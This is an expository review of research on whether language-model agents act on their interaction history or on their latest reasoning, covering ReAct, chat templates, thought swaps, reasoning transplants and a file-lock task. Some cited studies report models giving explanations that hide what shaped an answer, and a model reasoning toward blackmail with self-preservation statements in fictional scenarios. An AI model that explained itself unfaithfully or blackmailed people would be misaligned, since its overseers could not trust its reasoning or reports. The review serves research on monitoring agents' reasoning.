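# Whether Language-Model Agents Use Their Interaction History or Mainly Their Latest Reasoning Step

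## What an agent has in front of it when it acts

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps and reads the result of each action before it chooses the next. The environment may be a web browser, a code repository or a simulated kitchen. At each step the model usually writes some brief reasoning, issues a command and gets text back. All of this is added to the prompt, so when the model issues its twentieth command, the prompt contains the previous nineteen steps and the reasoning it has just written.

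The command might depend on the whole record, or almost entirely on the last few sentences of reasoning. It might also depend on the record indirectly, through those sentences. The difference matters to people who want to shorten an agent's prompt or supervise an agent by reading its reasoning.

### The loop of thought, action and observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loop that many agents still run. Researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately, with a model either reasoning in text or issuing commands. Yao and colleagues let one model do both. It could output an *action*, which is a command to the environment, or a *thought*, which is free text that joins the prompt but changes nothing in the environment. The text that the environment returns after an action is an *observation*. They added thoughts because picking the right command from a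 long record can take a lot of computation, and the model can do part of it in a thought. So the original design assumed that a thought would draw on the record.

One of their example runs takes place in ALFWorld, a text game that simulates a household. The task is to put a clean knife on a countertop. The model, Google's PaLM-540B with a few worked examples in its prompt, has searched the cabinets and drawers and has just reached countertop 2, where the game lists a knife among other objects. The next three commands go like this:

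1. The model writes a thought that it has found a knife and needs to take it. It issues the command to take the knife, and the game confirms that it has picked the knife up.
2. The model writes a thought that it has the knife and must now go to the sink and clean it. It issues the command to go to the sink, and the game lists what is there: a fork, a lettuce and a spatula.
3. The model issues the command to clean the knife in the sink, with no new thought, and the game confirms.

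For the third command, the model needed to know that the agent was holding a knife, which the latest observation does not mention. That information appears in the game's earlier reply and in the model's own thought from step 2, which also contains the plan to clean the knife. The command could have come from either place, and we can't tell which by reading the run.

(Step 3 lacks a thought because Yao and colleagues let the model decide when to write one in this game. Later set-ups tend to be stricter. The ALFWorld prompt in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) demands a thought and then an action at every turn, and each turn joins the conversation history of all previous steps.)

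Two other runs of the same task failed. In one, the model wrote no thoughts. It took the knife, walked to a different countertop and tried to wash the knife in a sink it had not gone to. The game reported that nothing happened, and the model cycled through the same few commands until the run ended. In the other, the model wrote thoughts that only restated the immediate subgoal. It wrote that it needed to find a clean knife, then picked up the unwashed one and put it on the countertop. After that it repeated one thought and one command, though the game kept reporting that nothing happened. Yao and colleagues suspect that the first thought led the model to treat the knife as clean. In both runs, the prompt contained everything the agent needed, but the agent did not use it. These are single runs of a 2022 model, so they don't show how agents behave in general.

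Over 134 games, the best of six prompts with thoughts succeeded 71% of the time, against 45% for the best prompt without them. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the usual explanation of such gains. It attributes them to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, and finds that small changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, hurt performance. Whichever explanation is right, a success rate doesn't show what any particular command depended on.

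### What the prompt contains

Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, give a compact notation for the loop. Write *h* for the history up to the previous action and *o* for the latest observation. Together they form the context, *c* = (*h*, *o*). The model draws a thought τ from its distribution given the context, and then draws an action *a* from its distribution given the context with that thought added:

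τ ~ P(τ | *c*), then *a* ~ P(*a* | *c*, τ)

*h* contains the task instruction and the earlier observations, actions and thoughts. Observations come from the environment, whereas thoughts come from the model and can be wrong, so it is better to name them separately. *Interaction history* here means the earlier observations and actions, and *retained reasoning* means the earlier thoughts that stay in the prompt. The *current thought* is the thought the model writes just before the action in question.

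Published notation varies on whether the context includes the agent's reasoning. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, write the context as observations and actions only, but note that agents commonly append their reasoning as well. They call the full history "sufficient by construction" because nobody has deliberately removed any of it. Sufficiency here means that the information is available to the model, which does not guarantee that the model uses it, as the knife runs show.

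Whether an agent's prompt includes its earlier reasoning depends on the *chat template*, the rule that turns a list of messages into the single stream of text a model reads. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports that the templates of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two generations of open-weight models, remove earlier reasoning by default. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, the Qwen3 template finds the latest user message that is not part of a tool call, keeps the reasoning after that message and removes any earlier reasoning.

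Under this rule, the same model on the same task may or may not have its earlier thoughts in its context, depending on how a developer labelled the messages. If the agent's software passes each observation to the model as a tool result, the boundary stays at the user's original request, and every thought since that request is kept. If the software passes each observation as an ordinary user message, every new observation moves the boundary forward and removes the thoughts before it. This is presumably why the two descriptions of the Qwen templates sound different.

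Other formats keep more. According to *thinking history*, a page by Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, the GLM 5.3 template keeps all earlier reasoning by default. The templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 keep the reasoning produced since the last real user query, and Qwen 3.6 adds an option to preserve earlier reasoning.

Anthropic has handled its Claude models' earlier reasoning in more than one way. A 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* states that the company's interface automatically strips reasoning from previous turns, so the model no longer sees it. Tool use was an exception. Anthropic's *extended thinking* told developers to pass back the reasoning from the last assistant message, unmodified, to keep the reasoning continuous. An Anthropic support page describes keeping more of the record. Developers send the reasoning blocks back with each exchange so that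 Claude has the whole conversation, and the model does not see any blocks they drop.

Even when a template deletes an agent's earlier reasoning, the agent may still see a summary of it. A reasoning model often writes a hidden block of reasoning followed by a visible reply, and templates that strip the block keep the reply. In one set of runs by Mouseli and Moayedi, 72% of one model's replies and 83% of the other's contained a short reasoning note.

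### Two routes from the history to the action

The notation shows why the question needs splitting. If the thought can vary, the probability of an action given the context is a sum over all the thoughts the model might write:

P(*a* | *h*, *o*) = Σ P(τ | *h*, *o*) × P(*a* | *h*, *o*, τ)

The history appears twice on the right-hand side. In the first factor it influences which thought the model writes. In the second it influences the action after the thought is already there. "Does the agent use its history?" therefore contains three separate questions:

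- Does the current thought draw on the history?
- With the current thought fixed, does the history still move the action?
- Do earlier thoughts matter once the model has written a new one?

The last of these needs its own experiments, because retained reasoning is the one part of *h* that a developer can delete without deleting any evidence about the environment. ("Matter" could also mean two things here: an old thought might change the action directly, or change what the new thought contains.)

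An experimenter can separate the two routes by taking two histories, and the thought the model writes after each, and testing all four combinations of history and thought. Suppose the agent in the knife example is standing at the countertop with the knife in its hand, and the latest observation is the same in both histories, but the agent washed the knife earlier in only the first. After the first history, the model writes that the knife is clean and that it should put the knife down. After the second, it writes that the knife still needs washing. The invented numbers below give the probability that the agent puts the knife down in each combination.

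| | Thought: "clean, put it down" | Thought: "still needs washing" |
|---|---|---|
| **History: knife washed** | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| **History: knife not washed** | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Ordinary runs produce only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where each history comes with its own thought. The other two cells require a *thought swap*, in which one history is followed by the thought the model wrote for the other.

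The *direct effect of the history* is how much the action changes when the history changes and the current thought stays fixed. This compares cells within a column, and with the "clean" thought it is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. The *effect through the thought* is how much the action changes because a different history leads the model to write a different thought. This compares cells within a row, and with the unwashed history it is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The two effects add up to 0.90, the whole difference between the two ordinary runs.

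Doing the sum in the other order gives 0.85 through the thought and 0.05 directly. The total is still 0.90, but the split changes because, in this example, the history matters more under one thought than under the other. Reporting only one order can understate or overstate the direct effect.

The swaps are necessary because the ordinary runs fit opposite explanations. If the 0.10 and the 0.80 in the table were exchanged, the agent would follow the history almost regardless of what it had just written. Its ordinary runs would look the same. It would still put down the washed knife and decline to put down the dirty one, each time after a sensible thought.

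A second, careless agent can be compared with the agent in the table. It responds to each combination of history and thought with the same four probabilities, but it writes "clean, put it down" after both histories. It puts the knife down with probability 0.95 when the knife is washed and 0.80 when it is not. The history therefore changes this probability by 0.15, compared with 0.90 for the first agent. Both agents follow their latest thought equally closely, since they share the same table, so an agent can follow its latest thought without ignoring its history. The agents differ in whether the thought is *grounded*, meaning that it agrees with what the history shows about the current state. The real run in which the model kept trying to put down a knife it had already put down looks a lot like the careless agent.

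Kim and colleagues conclude that a model with a structured thought in its prompt relies "predominantly" on that thought and depends much less on the broader history. Their demonstration uses one ALFWorld history with either no thought or one of three different thoughts, and compares the resulting action probabilities. This fills in one row of the table, where the history is fixed and the thought varies. It is good evidence that the thought affects the action, but testing whether the history has a reduced direct effect requires filling in a column, by changing the history while keeping the thought fixed. The experimenters also put wrong or conflicting information in two of the three thoughts. Inserting such a thought tests how far the action will follow a piece of text. It measures an effect of the history only if the model would have written that thought itself after some other history.

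Mouseli and Moayedi tested all four combinations of two histories and the thoughts their models had written for each, and found that the action mostly matched the thought. Experimenters using such a design must also decide how to handle earlier thoughts kept in the history. If they remove the washing of a knife from the record but leave an old thought saying that the knife is now clean, the changed history still contains the fact they meant to remove, and the direct effect of the observations will look smaller than it is.

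## Experiments that alter or insert the thought

An experimenter can test whether an action depends on the current thought by changing that thought and keeping everything before it the same. Kim and colleagues did this in the ALFWorld comparison from the previous section. Their agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and had to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can. After two rounds of thought, action and observation, it had just opened the microwave.

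Without a thought, the model favoured heating the apple but gave some probability to putting it somewhere or going elsewhere. A thought that fitted the task concentrated the probability on appropriate actions. The two thoughts with wrong or conflicting information made inappropriate actions more likely.

The same experimenters also compared an agent that wrote thoughts with one that issued actions directly, over 134 ALFWorld tasks. They measured how undecided each agent was with the entropy of its action probabilities:

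H = −Σ P(*a*) log P(*a*)

Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and rises as probability spreads over more actions. Average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithm is natural, the first value corresponds to an even choice among three or four actions, and the second to having most of the probability on one.

Neither measurement establishes that the agent relies "predominantly" on the thought. An agent that ignores its thoughts completely could still have low entropy. For example, it might put the knife down with probability 0.95 if the history shows that it washed the knife, and with probability 0.05 if not. Its entropy would be about 0.2 in both cases, lower than the 0.30 that Kim and colleagues measured, even though its choice depends only on the history. Entropy measures how concentrated the action probabilities are under one history, so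 it can't measure the history's direct effect, which is the difference in those probabilities between two histories.

Entropy would probably fall even in an agent that used its history heavily, because a ReAct thought often ends by stating the next move, for example that the agent needs to take the spray bottle it has just found. In such cases, the model mostly chooses its action while writing the thought, with the whole history in the prompt.

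The comparison of thoughts is better evidence, but it covers one decision by one small model and never varies the history.

### Placebo thoughts in the worked examples

A year earlier, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* came close to the opposite conclusion. The experimenters edited the thoughts in the worked examples at the start of an ALFWorld prompt. In one version, they replaced the thoughts with what they called placebo guidance, a stock prompting phrase that contained nothing about the task. In another, they moved all the thoughts before the first action in each example. If thoughts help because they guide the next action, the placebo should ruin performance and moving the thoughts should hurt it.

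| Model | Original examples | Placebo thoughts | All thoughts at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 30% | 46.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7% | 41% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 36.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 30% | 50% |

The three OpenAI models did about as well or better with placebo thoughts. The experimenters concluded that neither the content of the thoughts nor their placement between actions explains ReAct's success. Claude Opus is awkward for this conclusion, since it was the best of the four with the original examples and lost almost half its successes with the placebo. (GPT-4 and Claude Opus played only 60 games each, so their percentages are rough.)

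The experimenters also found that the 2024 models were bad at acting on their thoughts. The next command after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 80% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

These experiments changed the examples but not the thoughts that the agent wrote during the game. A model that has seen placebo examples can still work out its next command from the record without writing the steps down. So the results suggest that some models did not need informative examples of thoughts to reach their fairly low success rates. But they don't show whether an action follows a thought once the thought is there, because an agent could do equally well with empty thoughts and still go wrong after a false one.

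### Transplanting reasoning between grids

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited an agent's live reasoning for hundreds of decisions. The agent is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It moves one cell at a time through a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text, where it must collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the prompt shows the whole current grid and whether the agent has the key. The model reasons for a median of 1,480 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and then outputs left, right, up or down.

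The prompt contains no earlier grids, actions or thoughts, so the experiments compare the influence of the agent's reasoning only with that of its current observation. They can't show how an agent would treat an interaction history, which Mouseli and Moayedi study with swaps between histories.

The experimenters measured which action the model favoured partway through its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off, appending a fixed phrase that prompts for an immediate answer, and reading the probabilities of the four directions. The result is called a *forced action* because the model cannot reason further before answering. They did this at 98,310 points in 1,276 decisions.

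The probability of the action the agent eventually took averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable action changed six times on average before it settled, at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues define the settling point as the earliest point after which the most probable action never changes, so it can be identified only once the reasoning is over. Even when the eventual action had a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that the most probable action would change later.

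So the model did not usually begin with a decision and then write a justification for it, although about half the reasoning came after the preference had settled. Much of the reasoning before that point was about the observation. By the experimenters' count, 68% of the sentences before the settling point read or reconstructed the grid, against 29% afterwards. (gpt-oss-20b itself sorted the sentences, with a precision of 0.73 for this category.)

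In the transplants, the experimenters took the grid from one decision, A, and followed it with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision, B, in which the agent had chosen a different action. They made 396 such pairs, using roughly the first 10%, 50% or 90% of B's reasoning, and forced an action after each. B's action received an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they included. The action the agent had originally chosen for A's grid received 0.13 to 0.17. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the forced action in only 5.8% of cases and produced the intended action in 1.0%.

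The grid still had some influence. At the 90% cut, the model gave the reasoning's action an average probability of 0.97 in control pairs, where the grid matched the reasoning, and 0.67 when the grid did not match. The difference of 0.30 roughly estimates the observation's direct effect when the reasoning is almost complete. About half of the lost probability went to A's action and the rest to directions that neither decision had chosen, so part of the drop came from the model becoming less certain rather than shifting toward A's action.

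The shortest transplants are harder to explain. In ordinary runs, the eventual action had an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning. But when the first tenth of B's reasoning was placed after a foreign grid, B's action had a probability of about 0.6 or more. The pairs may have come from more one-sided decisions. Okcu and colleagues do not explain the difference, so transplants cut later in the reasoning are safer evidence.

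### Inserting a single sentence

A much smaller edit often changed the grid agent's action. At 240 points in the reasoning, the experimenters added a sentence in which the model appears to check the grid again and then names its second choice as the correct move. The table leaves out the 39 cases in which the agent eventually took that action anyway and covers the other 201.

| Probability of the eventual action before the insertion | Forced action switches to the named action |
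|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form that named no action changed the favourite action in only 9.6% of cases. A sentence that endorsed the current favourite raised that action's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989. The effects therefore came mostly from the content of the inserted sentence rather than from the interruption.

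Timing partly explains the resistance at high confidence. Confidence rises as the reasoning goes on, and late insertions generally had less effect. The correlation between confidence and switching shrank from −0.42 to −0.18 when the experimenters controlled for position.

The inserted sentence is also worded as a description of the grid. When the model follows it, a false description has outweighed the real observation, which is still in the prompt. This shows strong dependence on recent text, but it doesn't show that the model ignores evidence, since the sentence may work because it looks like evidence. A recommendation that didn't mention checking the grid might have worked less well.

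### Information that the grid agent had but did not use

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model separate questions about the grid, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. It answered 82.8% correctly before its favourite action settled and 83.0% afterwards. Its favourite action changed 682 times in this sample, but any of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only 14 of those occasions. In three decisions, the agent walked into a wall even though the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. A separate question can therefore retrieve information that the model did not use when it chose the action.

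The study also measured the belief-action gap that its title refers to, which is the value the agent gives up by taking its actual action instead of the best action under its estimated belief. The experimenters estimated which state of the game the model represented from its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They estimated how much it valued each state from its choices. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the estimated belief became less precise. So reasoning seems to have helped the model use its information to choose better actions, without giving it a clearer picture of the grid.

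Editing the activations had much less effect than editing the text. The experimenters edited the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where they could predict fairly well how firmly the model had decided. When they added a pattern associated with a particular action, the model chose that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random pattern of the same size. When they replaced the whole 12-token state with one from a point where the model favoured another action, the model chose that other action in 20.8% of cases.

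These edits left the earlier reasoning intact for the model to read, which may be why they had so little effect. The experimenters also knew of no pattern that works in this model, so they had no successful case to check their steering method against. They do not conclude that the activations are causally irrelevant.

### Injected hints outside agent tasks

The grid-world model had to act immediately after each insertion. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) let models continue reasoning after an insertion, though not in an agent task. They asked 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". Each question had one item that the models almost always included, which was Einstein in this example.

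The experimenters then began the model's reasoning with a hint to leave that item out. A plausible hint gave a superficially reasonable justification, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. An extreme hint was to avoid him because he was human and the writer hated humans. The table gives the share of answers that still included the expected item, over 45,000 answers in all.

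| Model | No hint | Plausible hint | Extreme hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% |

These effects are large, and further reasoning usually did not undo them. But the questions are matters of opinion, and nothing in the prompt contradicts the hint. Leaving Einstein off a list does not conflict with any observation, whereas an agent that writes that a dirty knife is clean has evidence to the contrary in its history. The experiment supports the claim that reasoning text influences what comes after it, but it does not estimate how strong that influence is compared with an interaction history's.

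A small case study in the same paper suggests that the location of the hint matters. The model attributed the omission to the user when the hint was in the user's message, but presented it as its own decision when the hint was in its own reasoning. This may partly explain why a false thought can be more damaging than the same false sentence elsewhere in the prompt, although the case study compared how the model framed the hint, not how often it complied.

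Hao and colleagues also asked the models why the item was missing. After extreme hints, the models gave the injected reason in between 1.0% (Qwen3-8B) and 17.9% (Qwen3-235B) of cases, and they usually offered an unrelated justification instead. An agent's later explanation of an action is therefore poor evidence of which text the action depended on.

### Text that the model would not have written

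The grid transplants and the injected hints use *off-policy text*, meaning text the model would be unlikely to write at that point. The model may respond to such text differently than to its own thoughts. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in fictional scenarios where a model may blackmail someone or threaten to expose private information. They inserted sentences that might discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

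Some of the sentences were off-policy, meaning that the experimenters wrote them by hand or took them from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. The experimenters produced the others by *resampling*, in which they had the model generate many possible next sentences from the reasoning so far and kept those that expressed the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, while the resampled sentences had much larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing altogether.

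Handwritten and resampled sentences differed much less in their immediate effect than in their effect on final decisions. In the blackmail scenario, the model's plan changed just after the insertion for 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of resampled ones, though handwritten sentences more often had no local effect (25% against 11%). Presumably the models often reasoned their way back to the original plan after a sentence that did not fit.

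If off-policy text generally has less influence than a model's own thoughts, then the large effects in the grid world and the list questions understate how closely actions follow reasoning. The experiments would also overstate the direct effect of the observation or the history, because a model that discounts a strange thought has to rely on something else. But the bias may not always run in this direction. The hint about hating humans is extremely off-policy, yet the Qwen models followed it more than 90% of the time. That hint gave a direct instruction on a low-stakes question, whereas the sentences about blackmail only expressed reservations.

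Resampling could make agent experiments fairer if experimenters held one history fixed, sampled many thoughts, and compared the actions that followed. This works only for thoughts that the model sometimes writes after that history. If the model never writes that an unwashed knife is clean, the experimenter has to insert that sentence. The off-policy problem therefore remains for the thoughts that conflict most with the history.

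Macar and colleagues also moved reasoning between prompts that differed much less than two grids do. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they chose a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, added the first few sentences of that reasoning after the question, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with more and more of the reasoning.

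The hinted answer became more common as they added sentences, usually gradually rather than with a jump at one sentence. The hint clearly acted through the thought, because the reasoning it had influenced still affected the answer after the hint was gone, even though no single sentence revealed the hint's influence. If agents' thoughts work like this, a thought can depend on a part of the history that it never mentions, and a supervisor who reads the thought will not be able to tell which earlier observations shaped it.

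If deleting a thought from a model's reasoning does not change its action, the model may have written the same thought again as it continued. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until a sentence's content no longer appeared anywhere later in the reasoning, and counted the attempts this took. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Fully removing sentences that formed a plan had larger effects.

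### Actions forced before the reasoning is finished

A forced action shows what the model would do if it were stopped at that point. If it could keep reasoning, it might notice that the inserted text is wrong. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that reasoning models often do. They disturbed the reasoning of nine open-weight models on maths, science and logic problems, for example by adding a wrong step or an invented fact, and then let each model continue. The models mostly still reached the right answer. Every model had solved these problems before the experiment, and the problem statement was still in the prompt, so they were well placed to recover.

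This is a serious objection to the early cuts in the grid world, where the model would normally have written hundreds more tokens. It is weaker for cuts near the end. At the last point Okcu and colleagues tested in each decision, the forced action matched the agent's actual action in all 1,276 cases.

The objection also matters less for agents that write a short thought and then act immediately, as the ReAct agents in ALFWorld do. A forced action is close to their normal behaviour, because they can't correct a mistaken thought until the next step, after the environment has responded.

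A model that recovers from a false step may still base its action on its latest reasoning. It may return to the problem statement and write a better step, which the answer then follows. In that case, the earlier context affects the answer through the new thought. To estimate the direct effect of the history, an experimenter has to prevent the model from writing that thought, which forcing the action does.

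### Changes that come from a broken format

Cutting or replacing reasoning also disrupts its format, and a model may react to that disruption instead of to the missing content. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. In its experiments, Qwen3-8B reads the transcript of a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent. This is a single decision, without an agent's loop of actions and observations. When it should have stayed silent, the model spoke 23% of the time with its normal reasoning and 99% of the time with reasoning switched off. Anything that disrupts the model's usual reasoning is therefore likely to make it speak more often.

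When the experimenters cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of the decisions changed. When they used neutral filler text of matching length, 40.3% changed, so the first result does not by itself show that the second half of the reasoning mattered. Nearly all of the changes were towards speaking, as one would expect if the model was falling back on its default.

Mendi and Bent attribute the gap of 12.6 percentage points to the content of the reasoning, arguing that keeping the first half of the real reasoning pulls the decision back towards the original. This holds only if the filler replaced all of the reasoning, and the paper's descriptions of the filler are inconsistent on that point. If it replaced only the second half, both conditions contained the same real reasoning, and the gap measures the disruption the filler caused. The estimate is also unstable. In versions of the model that the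 experimenters trained further, the gap ranged from −7 to +11 points, and its sign changed between runs with the same training objective.

The format problem is most serious in experiments that delete reasoning and count how many decisions change, because any change counts as dependence. In the grid world, the neutral sentence changed the model's favourite action in 9.6% of cases, while the sentence naming an action redirected the model to that action in at least 62.5%. A broken format would not explain why the model chose the named direction, or why it dropped Einstein and kept the other scientists.

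## A file-lock task that separates reasoning from history

In the grid task, the agent's latest observation was the only alternative to its reasoning as a basis for choosing an action. Mouseli and Moayedi built a task in which the agent often has to combine facts from different points in its history to know which actions the rules allow. They ran it mainly with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

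### Locks that change without being shown

The agent operates a small file system by typing one command per turn. Three log files and a report file are spread over two directories, and each file is either locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file from /logs to /archive, leave locked files alone, and make sure the report is locked at the end.

The opening message lists each file as locked or unlocked. After each of commands 2, 4 and 6, a background job picks a file at random and toggles its lock. The next observation includes the file's name but not its new lock state, and listing a directory doesn't show the locks either. The agent can check one file with the command *stat*, but that uses a turn, and an episode lasts at most eight turns.

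Even so, the agent never has to guess. The visible history fixes every lock by a simple rule:

current lock = last stated value, reversed if the number of toggles since then is odd

The last stated value for a file's lock can come from the opening message, a check, or the agent's own command to lock or unlock the file. A program that replayed the history using these values recovered every lock exactly. Since the history is complete, any error the agent makes about a lock comes from how the model handled that history.

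The main measure is the *violation rate*. It is the share of the agent's attempts to move or delete a not-yet-archived file where that file is locked. The system refuses these commands, so violations do no damage. An agent could keep its violation rate low by attempting very little, so the experimenters also counted completed tasks.

### One episode by hand

Mouseli and Moayedi print a full episode in which Qwen3-8B acts without reasoning. The opening message lists alpha.log as unlocked and beta.log, gamma.log and report.txt as locked.

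| Turn | Command | Reply | What the history now implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cd /logs | now in /logs | no change |
| 2 | ls | beta.log and gamma.log are here; job toggled gamma.log | gamma.log is unlocked |
| 3 | stat gamma.log | unlocked | no change |
| 4 | mv gamma.log | moved; job toggled beta.log | beta.log is unlocked |
| 5 | stat beta.log | unlocked | no change |
| 6 | mv beta.log | moved; job toggled beta.log | beta.log is locked again |
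| 7 | stat beta.log | locked | no change |
| 8 | done | | no change |

Both of the agent's file moves were allowed, so it committed no violations. But it used three of its eight turns to check locks whose state it could have worked out from the history. Before turn 3, for example, the history showed that gamma.log started locked and that the job had toggled it once. The check at turn 7 was also unnecessary because beta.log was already in the archive. The agent still completed the task, since it archived both log files from /logs, and report.txt stayed locked throughout.

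Qwen3-8B used *stat* an average of 2.96 times per episode without reasoning and about 1.5 to 1.7 times with it. The reasoning agents' lower violation rates, reported below, therefore did not come from checking more often.

### Writing reasoning and keeping it

The experimenters wanted to separate the benefit of writing a new thought from the benefit of having old thoughts in the prompt. In the condition without reasoning, the chat template inserted an empty thought block, so the model had to write its command immediately. According to Hugging Face, the Qwen3 template switches reasoning off this way. In the other three conditions, the model reasoned at every turn, and they varied how much of each earlier reply stayed in the prompt. The observations and executed commands always stayed in the prompt.

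| Condition | Violation rate, Qwen3-8B | Violation rate, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, only earlier commands kept | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Reasoning, only earlier commands kept | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning, earlier visible replies kept | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Reasoning, earlier reasoning and replies kept | 1.4% | 3.4% |

For Qwen3-8B, writing reasoning at each turn lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the earlier reasoning as well lowered it by another 0.5 points, from 14 violations in 737 attempts to 10 in 696. The corresponding reductions for Qwen3.5-9B were 10.4 and 1.4 points. Qwen3-8B completed 44% of its episodes without reasoning and 76% when it reasoned at each turn but kept only the commands in its history, so the reasoning agents did not avoid violations by doing less of the task.

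The difficulty of counting toggles does not fully explain why reasoning helps, because agents without reasoning also made errors on files whose lock had never changed since the opening message. The model only had to look up the value for these files, yet 12.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move them and 10.1% of Qwen3.5-9B's were violations. With reasoning, the rates were at most 0.4% and 1.7%. None of these violations came before the first toggle of the episode, which suggests that updates about one file interfere with the model's use of facts about the others. Mouseli and Moayedi raise this possibility but did not test it.

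Without a reasoning step, the agent often failed to act on a correct and unambiguous fact in its history. The prompt held the same record of events in both conditions, and the agent used it better when it reasoned first. The large benefit of reasoning therefore does not show that the agent bypassed its history.

Keeping earlier reasoning had some effects that the violation rate does not capture. Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters of reasoning per turn when its earlier reasoning was kept, presumably because it could reuse earlier results, and about 8,300 when it was removed. Qwen3.5-9B completed 65% of its tasks with its earlier reasoning and 53% without it, mainly because it finished with the report locked more often when the reasoning was kept. Every prompt included the instruction to lock the report, and the experimenters did not examine what in the earlier reasoning helped.

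How much old reasoning helps also depends on the length of the episode. The experimenters extended the task to sixteen turns and seven toggles. In a first version of the study, Qwen3-8B's violation rate in these episodes was 6.4% with reasoning and 29.1% without it, compared with 3.1% and 24.0% in eight-turn episodes with the same limit on reasoning. They later repeated the long episodes with a higher limit and all the retention conditions, and found that keeping earlier reasoning helped at this length. It also helped agents that did not reason at the current turn. Both results make sense if old reasoning stores intermediate results, which are more useful when the agent has more to recompute or cannot recompute them. The 0.5 points are therefore not a general estimate of how much retained reasoning helps.

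A side experiment shows that a retention test can easily mislead, because hiding a model's earlier reasoning can also make it stop reasoning. Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of the model before its training for chat, has no chat template, so the experimenters gave it the history as plain text. Its violation rate was 32.6% without reasoning, 32.4% when it could reason but saw only its earlier commands, and 18.9% when it also saw its earlier reasoning. When the history contained only commands, the model mostly wrote only commands, producing fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in 82% of turns, against 16% when it had earlier reasoning to imitate. The last two rates therefore mostly compare an agent that reasoned with one that had stopped, and they don't establish that old reasoning matters a great deal and new reasoning not at all. The chat-trained Qwen3-8B also mostly stopped reasoning in this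 format.

### When a later event makes a note wrong

In the retention results, old reasoning was usually still correct. Mouseli and Moayedi next tested what happens when it goes out of date. For each model, they took 150 saved decisions in which an earlier visible reply included a note on whether a file was locked. They compared each prompt with and without an announcement that the background job had since toggled that file's lock. In half of the cases, the file was unlocked in the note and the toggle locked it, and in the other half the states were reversed. Most of the announcements were synthetic, added to the saved history by the experimenters.

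The table shows how many times out of 75 the agent tried to move (or, in principle, delete) the file, first without the toggle and then with it. The note was in the prompt throughout.

| Model and mode | Toggle locks the file | Toggle unlocks the file |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 36 → 31 | 3 → 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 52 → 21 | 0 → 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 33 → 17 | 0 → 0 |
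| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 40 → 1 | 0 → 8 |

The experimenters measure *update sensitivity*, the change in the share of decisions that move the file, counted as positive when it goes in the right direction. When the toggle locked the file, Qwen3-8B's sensitivity was (52 − 21)/75 = 0.41 with reasoning and (36 − 31)/75 = 0.07 without it. Over both directions of the toggle, reasoning raised sensitivity by 0.26 for Qwen3-8B and 0.21 for Qwen3.5-9B. The gains were roughly similar when the notes were deleted, at 0.21 and 0.16.

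For Qwen3-8B, these figures make reasoning look safer than it was. The agent with reasoning still tried to move the newly locked file 21 times, compared with 31 times for the agent without reasoning. Much of its higher sensitivity comes from the cases where the file was unlocked, in which it moved the file 52 times and the agent without reasoning did so 36 times. The announcement had some direct effect on the commands of the agent without reasoning, which checked the file's lock 21 times after the toggle and 10 times otherwise, but it rarely stopped that agent from moving the file.

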